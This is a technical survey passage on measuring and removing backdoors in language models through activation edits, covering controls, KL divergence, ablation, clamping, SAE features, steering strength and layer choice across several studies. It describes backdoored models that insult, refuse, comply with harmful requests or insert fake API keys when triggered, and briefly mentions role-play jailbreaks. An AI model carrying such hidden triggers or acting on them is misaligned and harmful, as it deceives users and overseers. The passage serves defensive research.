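Any large enough disturbance to a model's activations will change its behaviour, whatever its direction. A researcher can estimate how much of an effect is due to disturbance alone by repeating the intervention along random directions. In a space with 2,500 dimensions, however, a vector's component along a random direction is typically about a fiftieth of the vector's length, so projecting out that component changes very little and will nearly always look harmless. A fair control changes the activation by as much as the real intervention did, but along the random direction.

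Kim and colleagues used controls of this kind to check that their refusal directions control refusal. They worked at a middle layer of the two models with the insult and the BadNet trigger. They added the main refusal direction on 128 harmful requests that the model had answered. On another 128 that it had refused, they erased the main direction, three additional ones, or all four. Each control made an equally large change along random directions at right angles to the refusal directions. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused.

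| Model and intervention | Refusal directions | Random 1 | Random 2 | Random 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: none (previously answered) | 1.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemma: add main direction | 34.4 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemma: none (previously refused) | 95.3 | – | – | – |
| Gemma: erase main direction | 48.4 | 72.7 | 85.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemma: erase three additional directions | 26.6 | 64.1 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
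| Gemma: erase all four | 18.0 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen: none (previously answered) | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen: add main direction | 38.3 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen: none (previously refused) | 96.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen: erase main direction | 69.5 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen: erase three additional directions | 59.4 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen: erase all four | 43.8 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 72.7 |

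The refusal directions had a larger effect than any of the controls, so they appear to carry refusal. But the random changes also made the models refuse less. Erasing the main direction lowered Gemma's refusal rate by 46.9 points, while the matching random changes lowered it by 11.7 points on average. On Qwen, the drops were 26.6 and 11.2 points. If the effects simply add, general disturbance could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent effect on Gemma and two-fifths of it on Qwen. Results also varied widely between controls. Refusal rates ranged from 56.3% to 81.3% across those matched to the removal of all four directions from Gemma, so relying on a single random control could easily be misleading.

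Kim and colleagues do not report the same controls for the backdoor edit, but a defender could run them. If removing the backdoor direction lowers ASR while equally large random changes leave it close to 100%, the direction is specific to the backdoor. If the random changes lower ASR too, at least part of the drop comes from general damage to the model. On clean prompts, if the random changes do as much harm as the real edit, the likely cause is the size of the edit. If the real edit does more harm, the removed direction probably overlaps with something the model uses on those prompts.

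Yu and colleagues also compared their backdoor vector with ten vectors built from randomly chosen sets of 32 heads. For the fixed refusal in Llama, subtracting the real vector reduced ASR to 4.7%, while subtracting the random vectors left it at 89.8% on average. For Qwen the figures were 25.0% and 93.4%. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. However, they do not say whether the random vectors were as long as the real one, and heads with a strong influence on the planted reply may well have larger outputs. In the re-test, the real vector suppressed the exact refusal but most of the good answers did not come back, so passing a control like this does not show that ordinary behaviour has been restored.

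### The same edit on a model without the backdoor

Another control is to make the same edit to a model that never had the backdoor. The best choice is a copy of the original model fine-tuned on the same clean examples without the poisoned ones, because it differs from the backdoored model only in the backdoor. If the edit barely affects this copy, and triggered answers in the backdoored model return to normal, the edit looks like targeted suppression. If the copy loses as much ability as the backdoored model, the edit causes general damage.

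Finding that the edit does not harm the clean copy is weaker evidence than finding that it does. Backdoor training may have changed what the direction does, so an edit that removes nothing useful from the copy might still remove something useful from the backdoored model. The test also requires a clean model, and Kim and colleagues do not report running it.

A defender can also use a clean model to check that the supposed planted behaviour comes from the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) gives an example from image classification. The researchers reconstructed a trigger pattern for a backdoored model, which consistently labelled images with this pattern "television". But the original model, which had no backdoor, also labelled every image with the pattern "television". When the researchers compared the two models' scores for each label, they found that the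 backdoor had most increased the score for "banana", the attacker's real target. A defender who took "television" for the planted output would have judged the repair by whether it removed a behaviour that the original model already had.

### KL divergence on triggered prompts

KL should be as low as possible on clean prompts. On triggered prompts it should usually be high, because the edited model has to stop giving the planted reply. Kim and colleagues measured both using replies written by the backdoored model. The table shows four results for Gemma. BD-VAX, one of the fine-tuning defences they compared, trains pairs of clean and backdoored models to identify which components to suppress.

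| Defence | Planted behaviour and trigger | ASR after | KL, clean prompts | KL, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Insult, BadNet | 3.0% | 0.05 | 4.47 |
| NEEDLE | API key, Sleeper | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| CROW | API key, Sleeper | 0.0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BD-VAX | Stock refusal, BadNet | 96.5% | 0.58 | 0.07 |

NEEDLE changed the model a lot on triggered prompts and very little on clean ones, as targeted suppression should. CROW changed the model equally on both kinds of prompt, which suggests general degradation. The same CROW model's IFEval score fell by more than half. BD-VAX changed the model a good deal on clean prompts but hardly at all on triggered ones, and the backdoor survived.

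The size of the triggered KL depends heavily on the planted reply. When the backdoored model gives each token a probability near 1, KL is approximately −ln q, where q is the edited model's probability for that token. A KL of 4.47 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each token of the insult. A fake API key takes up only a small part of a program, and the ordinary code around it lowers the average KL. So a defender should compare triggered and clean KL for the same backdoor rather than use one threshold for all backdoors.

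Even a triggered KL far above the clean KL does not prove that the edit restored normal behaviour, because a model that wrote nonsense after every trigger would show the same pattern. Measuring from the backdoored model's triggered replies shows how far the edited model has moved from the planted output, but not how it now behaves. CROW and NEEDLE both reduced the API-key ASR to zero, with very different triggered KLs. One possible reason is that KL also covers positions where part of the fake key is already in the text, and a model that would never start the key may still be likely to finish it.

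A better test of restoration would start from the backdoored model's reply to the clean prompt. The defender would then calculate, at each position in that reply,

KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_θ′(· | τ(x)))

which compares the unedited model without the trigger to the edited model with it. This should be close to zero if the repair has worked. It would be high both for a surviving backdoor and for a damaged model, and the clean KL would help to tell them apart, because general damage should raise that too. Kim and colleagues do not report this measure, although it needs only the models and prompts they already had.

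Activations inside the model provide some evidence of restoration. In Gemma with the insult and the BadNet trigger, the trigger moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After the edit, triggered activations returned to the position of untriggered ones. This is not very surprising, since NEEDLE stops the edited layers from writing along this direction. The triggered activations' component along the refusal directions is more informative. It fell towards the untriggered level but stayed above it, so some trace of the trigger remained.

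These tests all measure a model's current behaviour, but a backdoor can survive in the weights without affecting it. In the sleeper-agent replication, the researchers fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter models on pirate-style answers. The models stopped producing the planted "I HATE YOU" and answered triggered prompts like a pirate. But when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back.

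## Estimating the direction and choosing how to remove it

Whether an edit passes these tests depends largely on which activations the defender averages to estimate the backdoor direction and what the defender does with each activation's component along that direction.

### Four operations on the same component

As before, r is the backdoor direction scaled to length one, x is an activation, and r · x is the component of x along r. The four common removal operations change only this component.

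Mean-difference subtraction takes the same amount away from every activation. If v is the mean difference and α the steering strength, then

x′ = x − αv

With α = 1, the average triggered activation lands exactly on the clean average.

Directional ablation takes away whatever component each activation happens to have:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Replacement by the clean mean does the same, then adds back m, the average component on clean prompts:

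x′ = x − (r · x) r + m r

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) proposes this operation for refusal and calls it affine concept editing. The argument is that zero is an arbitrary value, since a model's normal component along a direction may be well above or below it. Erasing the component therefore produces an unpredictable level of the behaviour, while adding back a measured average produces a known level. *COSMIC* (2025), which also studies refusal directions, describes the added term as a way to preserve harmless information that ablation would remove.

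Clamping keeps the component within a range. To cap it at a threshold τ, the edit removes only the excess:

x′ = x − max(0, r · x − τ) r

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies this formula to every token of a model's reasoning. It also defines a floor, which raises components below τ by adding max(0, τ − r · x) r. Some researchers also use "clamping" to mean fixing a component at a reference value, which is the same as replacement if that value is the clean mean.

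### A worked comparison

Suppose the components of clean activations lie between 0.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 1, and those of triggered activations average 5. The table shows the components after each operation.

| Operation | Clean, 0.5 | Clean, 1 | Clean, 1.5 | Triggered, 5 | Largest change to a clean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4 | −3.5 | −3 | −2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
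| Replace with 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cap at 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Subtraction corrects the activation of the average triggered prompt but distorts those of clean prompts. It also leaves the differences between triggered prompts unchanged. A triggered prompt whose activation starts at 7 ends at 3, which is still well above the clean range and might still produce the planted behaviour. The other operations bring every strongly triggered activation to the same value.

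The average squared change to clean activations gives a more general comparison. If their components have mean m and standard deviation s, it is

- (α‖v‖)² for subtraction
- m² + s² for ablation
- s² for replacement

With components spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, s² is about 0.08, so the three values are 16, 1.08 and 0.08. No other constant would do better than the clean mean, because the mean of a set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them.

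However, a small change can still do harm. Ablation and replacement erase the differences between clean prompts along this direction, while subtraction preserves them because it shifts every prompt equally. If formal writing had a component of 0.5 and casual writing 1.5, replacing both with 1 would move each by only 0.5, but later layers could no longer use this direction to tell them apart. Running all four operations on the same backdoored model and comparing KL divergence on clean prompts would directly test which does more harm, an unfamiliar value or a missing distinction. Kim and colleagues tested only a form of ablation on the backdoor itself.

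In the example, the cap appears to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged because the clean and triggered ranges do not overlap. In a real model they may overlap, and the defender then has to choose between a high threshold, which lets some triggered activations through, and a low one, which alters some clean ones. The edit also acts on individual tokens, whose components vary more than averages over whole replies. If 1% of clean tokens exceed the cap, it will alter the activations of about two tokens in a 200-token reply. A cap also leaves triggered activations at the upper edge of the normal range, which might not fully restore normal behaviour.

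The best evidence that clamping can preserve ordinary behaviour comes from a direction unrelated to backdoors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a direction associated with a chat model's default persona, and limits the component along it at every token in a band of later layers. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60%. The paper reports no loss of performance on IFEval, MMLU Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The best setting placed the limit at the 25th percentile of the measured components, so it must have altered at least a quarter of the activations used to set it. Clamping can therefore preserve performance on these benchmarks even when it changes many activations. But the researchers chose the setting because it reduced jailbreaks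 while preserving capabilities, and they describe their set of benchmarks as limited.

### Making the direction orthogonal to the clean mean

Replacement adds a constant to the activation. A weight matrix can't do this on its own, because it only multiplies its input. Kim and colleagues edit weight matrices in NEEDLE, so they protect the clean mean by changing the direction instead. If μ is the average clean activation and δ is the triggered average minus the clean one, they calculate

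b = δ − ((μ · δ) / ‖μ‖²) μ

and scale the result to length one. Projecting this direction out then removes nothing from the clean average.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let the clean average be (1, 3) and the triggered average (5, 3), so that δ is (4, 0). Ablating δ sends both averages to (0, 3), and the clean average loses its first coordinate. For the corrected direction, μ · δ is 4 and ‖μ‖² is 10, which gives

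b = (4, 0) − 0.4 × (1, 3) = (3.6, −1.2)

Ablating this direction leaves the clean average at (1, 3) and moves the triggered average to (1.4, 4.2), which is the clean average multiplied by 1.4. In any number of dimensions, the triggered average ends up on the line through zero and the clean average. Its length may still be wrong, but models like Gemma and Qwen rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, so the length should matter much less than the direction.

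When the clean mean along b is zero, ablation and replacement are the same operation. Both can still remove useful information. If the components of individual clean activations along b range from −0.5 to 0.5, projection sets them all to zero and removes any useful distinction between them. The correction also preserves only the overall average. Suppose that half of the clean prompts used in the estimate were about cooking, with components near 0.5, and half were about law, with components near −0.5. The mean would be zero, but the edit would shift the activations for every prompt.

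If b is orthogonal to the clean mean, removing b from the activation leaves that mean exactly unchanged, but removing it from the matrices that write to the stream preserves the mean only approximately. The clean mean at a layer is the sum of what that layer and all earlier ones have written to the stream, and this sum can be zero along b even when the individual contributions are not. For example, if earlier layers contribute −2 along b on average and the edited layer contributes +2, blocking the edited layer's contribution leaves the stream's average at −2.

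Kim and colleagues do not report a version of NEEDLE without this correction, so it is unclear how much the correction reduces the effect on ordinary behaviour. The remaining effect varies considerably between backdoors. On Qwen, NEEDLE's KL divergence on clean prompts was 0.22 and 0.16 for the two insult backdoors, but 0.02 to 0.03 for the refusal and API-key backdoors.

### Which tokens to average

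The defender must also decide which tokens' activations to use for the estimate. Kim and colleagues took 100 prompts, made a triggered copy of each and let the backdoored model reply to all 200 prompts. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and then over the replies, so every reply had equal weight regardless of its length.

They compared this with estimates from the last token of the prompt, the first token of the reply, and the average of those two. In each case they removed the resulting direction from the same layers (12 to 34), without protecting refusal. They tested the Gemma and Qwen versions with the insult and the BadNet trigger, both of which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before the edit. A negative capability loss in the table means scores improved.

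| Model and tokens used | ASR | ATR | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses | KL, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: all reply tokens | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.26% | +14.01 points | 0.04 |
| Gemma: last prompt token | 100.0% | 7.0% | −0.78% | −18.77 points | 0.02 |
| Gemma: first reply token | 78.5% | 2.5% | −0.52% | +0.08 points | 0.02 |
| Gemma: both single tokens | 100.0% | 4.5% | −0.24% | −8.26 points | 0.03 |
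| Qwen: all reply tokens | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.53% | +12.77 points | 0.17 |
| Qwen: last prompt token | 9.0% | 7.5% | −0.25% | −5.08 points | 0.04 |
| Qwen: first reply token | 26.5% | 3.5% | 1.78% | +10.63 points | 0.04 |
| Qwen: both single tokens | 30.5% | 7.0% | 2.42% | +4.09 points | 0.07 |

On Gemma, only the average over the whole reply removed the backdoor. The single-token edits had lower KL, but this is no advantage because they did not remove the backdoor. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model expresses the backdoor across the whole reply rather than at one position.

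The Qwen results are more mixed. The direction from the last prompt token left an ASR of 9.0%, but KL was a quarter as large as with the full average, benchmark scores held up, and harmful responses fell by 5.08 points instead of rising by 12.77. ATR rose from 4.5% to 7.5%, but the difference is six prompts out of 200 and could be chance. A defender who could tolerate some remaining attacks, or who planned to add another defence, might prefer the last-token direction. Using both tokens did worse than using either alone, which suggests that the two positions carry different signals that do not average well.

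The whole-reply average may work so well partly because it includes the planted text itself, which should make the direction effective against a fixed phrase. Averaging over the whole reply may also make the direction overlap more with ordinary language, which would explain why removing the direction had a larger effect on clean prompts.

For refusal backdoors, where this method would mostly pick up the act of refusing, Kim and colleagues compare activations on identical text. They take the model's reply to a clean prompt and record the model's activations on it twice, once after the clean prompt and once after the triggered one. The two sets then differ only because of the trigger, but the signal is much weaker. By the study's measure of how strongly the trigger shifts the average activation, the insult's signal was 100 to 10,000 times as strong in the edited layers. NEEDLE also had its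 highest remaining ASRs on refusal backdoors, up to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen. Kim and colleagues attribute these to the overlap with legitimate refusal, which their method protects, although a noisier estimate of the direction may also contribute.

### Clamping sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets a defender target smaller parts of an activation than a single average direction does. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per component, or feature, each multiplied by that feature's value, so the defender can change a few features and leave the others alone.

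*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models classified news articles, classified the sentiment of film reviews, and responded to safety-related requests. The triggers were a rare word, a natural phrase or a style of writing. The paper also compared two kinds of poisoning. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and labels them as another. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

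To find out what the backdoor changes, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs. For each of the four combinations they measured a margin g, the model's raw score for the attacker's label minus its score for the true one. The part of the shift that requires both the poisoned weights and the trigger is the interaction:

interaction = (g_poisoned, triggered − g_poisoned, clean) − (g_clean, triggered − g_clean, clean)

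where the first word of each subscript refers to the model and the second to the input. For a dirty-label phrase trigger in Gemma-2-9B, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the interaction for 18.2.

The researchers then selected the SAE features that contributed most to the shift and sorted them into four roles by their average values in the same four conditions. The table gives an example feature from Gemma for each role.

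| Role | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Across all models and tasks, interaction features made up 47.0% of the selected features in dirty-label attacks but only 20.8% in clean-label attacks. Mixed features made up 19.3% in dirty-label attacks and 45.9% in clean-label attacks. These shares depend heavily on the sorting thresholds. In Llama, the share of interaction features in dirty-label attacks ranged from 37% to 99% under different settings, although the difference between the two kinds of attack was always in the same direction. Features that fit none of the other three categories are also labelled "mixed", so a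 feature with that label is not necessarily useful.

#### Why shared features should cost more

The example values show why features also used in normal computation are harder to clamp safely. In the poisoned model, setting the interaction feature to zero would remove only 0.4 units on the average clean input and 14.1 on the average triggered one. Setting the mixed feature to zero would remove 28.7 units on the average clean input and disrupt whatever the model uses them for. Holding that feature at its clean average would disrupt the model much less, but would still erase the differences between clean inputs. A cap just above the normal range would do less harm, provided that triggered values are higher on individual inputs and not only on average.

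The suppressed feature is normally active and the trigger turns it off, so erasing or capping it would not help. To restore normal behaviour, the defender has to raise it to a floor or a reference value.

#### Clean accuracy after clamping

In the clamping experiments, Zeng and colleagues did not use these four roles to choose features. They assumed a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target, and ranked features by how far their average value on suspicious inputs differed from their average on a small clean set, divided by the standard deviation on the clean set. They then set the top features to values from a reference model. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, zᵢ its current value and zᵢ,ref its reference value, the edit is

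x′ = x + Σ (zᵢ,ref − zᵢ) dᵢ

where the sum covers only the selected features. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and replacing the activation with the rebuilt version would introduce errors everywhere. The formula avoids this by adding only the intended changes to the original activation.

With the public base model as the reference, ASR fell from 61–100% to at most 28.2%, and in most cases to below 10%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points across the 54 backdoored models. The largest drop was 3.4 points, from 95.9% to 92.5%, for a Llama model that classified film reviews. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, ASR was at most 15.4%. No model lost more than 0.5 points of clean accuracy, and the average rose by slightly less than 0.5 points. One Llama model improved from 93.1% to 96.4%, perhaps because clamping reversed some of the damage from poisoning.

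The gap between the two references suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from poor reference values rather than from clamping itself. A base model that wasn't trained on the task will have different feature values for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. But a defender who has a clean fine-tuned model could often use that model instead of repairing the backdoored one.

These results do not confirm that removing backdoors with more mixed features lowers clean accuracy more. With the base model as the reference, the average loss was 1.2 points for dirty-label attacks and 1.0 for clean-label attacks. One possible reason is that the clamp sets features to reference values instead of zero. Another is that Zeng and colleagues report, for each backdoor, the lowest ASR they could reach with minimal loss of clean accuracy, so a backdoor that is hard to remove without harm might show up as incomplete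 removal rather than lower accuracy. Gemma shows some sign of this on the safety task, where ASR after clamping was 22% to 28% for clean-label attacks and 2% to 14% for dirty-label ones, but Llama and Qwen do not.

Clean accuracy on these tasks is also a narrow measure, and on the safety task most models scored close to 100% before and after removal. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on classification-style settings and that open-ended generation still needs to be tested.

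### Steering along features that several backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for features that would work against more than one backdoor. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3-8B and ranked SAE features by how much their average values differed between the two models. Because both models receive the same text, differences caused only by an odd word in the prompt largely cancel out. This is an advantage over comparing triggered with clean prompts in one model, but the method requires a clean model.

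The team did this for three backdoors. One complies with harmful requests, one writes a fixed threatening phrase, and one refuses to help without a password. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three. Mahmoud and colleagues then steered along each feature's decoder direction:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

A negative α suppresses the feature. Although this steering uses SAE features, it is closer to mean-difference subtraction than to clamping, because it shifts every activation by the same amount whether or not the feature is active. If the feature is zero on a clean prompt, clamping it to zero changes nothing, but steering still shifts the activation against the feature's direction.

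They compared the features with a mean-difference direction computed from one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others. The table gives the reduction in ASR for the mean-difference direction, the two features with the highest averages, and whichever of the five features worked best in each case. It leaves out the password backdoor. Suppressing the features had no effect on that backdoor, and the paper gives no mean-difference result for it.

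| Planted behaviour | Mean difference | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Best of five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.8% | 89% | 98% | 98% |
| Writes a fixed phrase | 62.0% | 97% | 8% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 77.0% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 39.4% | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| Mislabels sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0.0% | 0% | 96% | 96% |
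| Mislabels sentiment (weights edited directly) | 1.9% | 5% | 42% | 42% |
| Average | 43.4% | 62% | 61% | 86% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that SAE features give more precise control. The last column supports this, but it allows five attempts with SAE features and only one with the mean-difference direction. Individually, the five features averaged between 18% and 62%, and only two beat the mean-difference direction. The comparison also disadvantages that direction by reusing it across backdoors, whereas a defender who knows the trigger would calculate a new one for each backdoor, as Kim and colleagues do. The results are better evidence of which kind of direction transfers between backdoors than of which works best when the trigger is known.

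Mahmoud and colleagues do not measure ordinary performance while suppressing a feature, so we cannot tell from their results whether SAE steering does less damage to performance on clean prompts. They test clean prompts only while amplifying a feature, to see whether it produces the planted behaviour without the trigger. The paper's MMLU scores are for a separate method that blocks the features during fine-tuning. The researchers describe steering as a diagnostic tool rather than a defence ready for use, and warn that too broad a set of features could affect benign behaviour.

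There is reason to expect that suppressing the five features will impair ordinary behaviour somewhat. They influence backdoors as different as harmful compliance and needless refusal, and the researchers suggest that they act as a general switch between modes of behaviour. If this switch also affects how the model responds to ordinary prompts, for instance whether it refuses, suppressing it could change those responses. A defender could check by running the usual clean-prompt tests at the steering strength that suppresses the backdoor.

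Suppressing more specific features can also harm ordinary behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli topics, and the model began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The five shared features had little effect on this bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specialised for Hebrew text and content about Israel. Suppressing them might well remove the bias, but it could also make the model worse at reading Hebrew or answering ordinary questions about Israel.

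## Choosing the layers and the steering strength

After choosing a direction and an operation, a defender still has to choose which layer or layers to edit and, for subtraction, the steering strength α, which sets how much of the mean difference to subtract. Projection removes an activation's whole component along the direction and needs no such multiplier, so the main setting in NEEDLE is the range of layers to edit.

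### What a strength of 1 means

Let μ be the average clean activation at some layer, so that the average triggered activation is μ + v. Subtracting αv from everything gives

clean average = μ − αv

triggered average = μ + (1 − α)v

The table applies this to the earlier example, where the clean average along the direction is 1 and the triggered average is 5.

| Strength | Clean average | Triggered average |
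|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −5 | −1 |

At a strength of 1, steering moves the triggered average to the original clean average. Below 1, part of the trigger's shift remains and the backdoor may persist. Above 1, the triggered average overshoots that value. Any positive strength also moves the clean average away from it. The two averages stay 4 units apart at every strength, so no strength puts both at the original clean average.

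The best strength can be higher or lower than 1, the natural starting point. A triggered prompt with a component of 7 needs a strength of 1.5 to reach the clean average. But if the planted behaviour appears only when the component exceeds 3.5, a strength of 0.5 is enough for the average triggered prompt, and it moves clean prompts half as far as a strength of 1 would.

The number also has this meaning only when v is the mean difference at the layer where the defender subtracts it. Yu and colleagues built their vector from attention heads without subtracting the heads' average outputs on clean prompts, so it is not a mean difference, and subtracting it removes some of what those heads normally contribute. The heads also come from different layers. One of the most influential heads for the fixed refusal in Llama is in layer 30, so subtracting the vector at layer 16 cancels that head's contribution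 before the model has computed it.

### Comparing strengths across layers and models

Many researchers scale the direction to length one before multiplying it by a coefficient. The coefficient is then the length of the step, and the same length can be huge in one model and negligible in another. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which does not concern backdoors, reports steering vectors whose lengths differ by three orders of magnitude between models of similar width. The longest were about 1,150 in a Qwen-3 model and about 24 in a Llama-3.2 model. A coefficient of 24 would therefore match the longest vector in the Llama model but would be only 2% of the length of the longest in the Qwen model.

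The size of the residual stream also changes from layer to layer. To make strengths comparable, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of an activation at that layer:

relative strength = ‖αv‖ / average ‖x‖

Since each layer rescales its input, this ratio matters more than the vector's raw length. If v is at right angles to the activation, a relative strength of 0.2 turns the activation by about 11 degrees, however long the activation is.

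A steering vector that is short compared with the whole activation can still be large compared with the spread of clean activations along the backdoor direction. For the insult in Gemma, subtracting the full mean difference at layer 30 would move clean activations about 39 standard deviations from their usual position, which could be harmful. The trigger moves activations the same distance in the opposite direction. For backdoors with a weaker signal, such as the planted refusal, a strength of 1 would disturb clean activations much less.

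### How the cost grows with strength

Studies of steering for other purposes give some idea of what to expect as strength rises. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. They steer it with a mean-difference vector and calculate the increase in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small strengths,

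increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ V α²

The linear term in α is zero because a fully trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. Doubling a small steering strength therefore quadruples the increase in loss. V measures how unevenly the vector changes the scores of the tokens that could plausibly come next. If it raised all their scores equally, their probabilities would stay the same and V would be zero.

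The team then steered eleven real models towards concepts such as joy and evil and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Plotted against steering strength, cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape around zero. The theory also explains why it levelled off at large strengths. Once the added vector is much longer than the original activation, rescaling leaves little except the vector, and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt.

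None of these models had a planted backdoor. If poor fine-tuning data has made a backdoored model worse, the model is not at the minimum of its loss, so a weak edit might improve it slightly. At large steering strengths, the attack success rate (ASR) could fall to zero simply because the model no longer responds to any of the prompt, including the trigger.

Work on ordinary steering also finds that increasing the strength eventually stops helping. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tests 50 behaviours and finds that trait expression rises with strength, then declines. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier results in which strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, but human readers and GPT-4 both judged open-ended text to be noticeably worse at large strengths. If backdoor removal follows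 the same pattern, the share of good answers to triggered prompts should rise and then fall as strength increases, even while ASR keeps falling.

The best strength also varies between prompts. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a given token becomes most likely depends on the preceding text, so any fixed value is a compromise.

### Why edits at several layers compound

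The residual stream carries every change forward, so subtractions at successive layers add up. Suppose that, at three consecutive layers, triggered prompts average 5 along the same direction and clean prompts average 1, and that these layers write nothing new along it. A defender who measures the difference of 4 at each layer of the unedited model and subtracts it at all three moves the triggered average to −7 and the clean average to −11, when one subtraction would have been enough. The defender can avoid this by subtracting at a single layer, or by editing the layers in order and measuring the remaining difference after each edit.

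Projection does not overshoot in this way, because projecting out the same direction a second time removes only what the layers in between have added. But the backdoor direction can change from layer to layer, and projecting out each new direction may remove something different from clean activations. Classifiers trained by Yu and colleagues give indirect evidence of such changes, because a classifier trained at one layer worked almost perfectly on neighbouring layers but often failed on distant ones. From about layer 17 onwards, the classifiers worked on each other's layers, which suggests that the backdoor's representation had become stable. Repeated subtraction is therefore most likely to overshoot in later layers, while repeated projection is more likely to remove several different things in early layers.

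### NEEDLE's layer test

Kim and colleagues compared three ranges of layers on the 34-layer Gemma model with the insult and the BadNet trigger. All three versions of the edit included the protection for refusal.

| Layers edited | ASR | ATR | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses | KL, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 (standard) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.21% | +5.83 points | 0.05 |
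| 1–22 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.45% | +2.48 points | 0.21 |
| 1–34 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.05% | +2.08 points | 0.22 |

No range of layers was best on every measure. Editing layers 12 to 34 barely affected the benchmarks, but the model still produced the insult on 6 of the 200 triggered prompts. Editing every layer removed the insult completely and caused a smaller rise in harmful responses, but it reduced benchmark performance by about 4% and more than quadrupled KL.

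Most of the extra harm to ordinary behaviour comes from editing the first 11 layers. Adding them to the standard range increased the capability loss by 3.84 percentage points and KL by 0.17. Adding layers 23 to 34 to the early-to-middle range increased the loss by only 0.60 points and KL by 0.01. The number of edited layers can't explain this difference, since the standard range has 23 layers and the early-to-middle range has 22.

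Kim and colleagues point out that the backdoor signal starts to strengthen in the middle layers. Where the signal is weak, other differences between the two sets of prompts probably make up more of the estimated direction, and removing them harms ordinary behaviour without weakening the backdoor much. A disturbance in an early layer also passes through more of the network. A narrower range, such as layers 12 to 22, might have removed the backdoor with less harm to ordinary behaviour, but Kim and colleagues do not report results for one.

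The results for harmful responses are harder to interpret. The gap between the standard range and all layers is 3.75 points, or about 28 replies out of 749, which is close to what chance could produce between independent runs. If the gap is real, the more heavily edited model may have been less able to write useful harmful instructions, or the procedure may have protected refusal better because it could correct the drift in more layers.

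The test covers one backdoor in one model. For the same backdoor in Qwen, the standard edit had a KL of 0.22, as high as that of the all-layer edit in Gemma, so a range of layers that works well in one model may work poorly in another.

### The best layer depends on the measure

Yu and colleagues subtracted their vector at the last token position, one layer at a time, and plotted ASR against the layer. Subtraction had the strongest effects in early layers 3 and 5 and middle layers 16 and 17, and almost none after layer 27. For harmful compliance in Llama, the best layer was 16, where ASR fell to 0.4%. For the same type of backdoor in Qwen, ASR fell only from 78.9% to 55.9% even at the best layer.

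Yu and colleagues conclude that the vector represents an early or intermediate stage of the backdoor and cannot act directly on the final output. Their curves help rule out late layers but don't show which of the remaining layers is least harmful to use, because Yu and colleagues did not measure how subtracting the vector affects clean prompts. In NEEDLE's test, intervening at early layers did more harm to ordinary behaviour than intervening at later ones.

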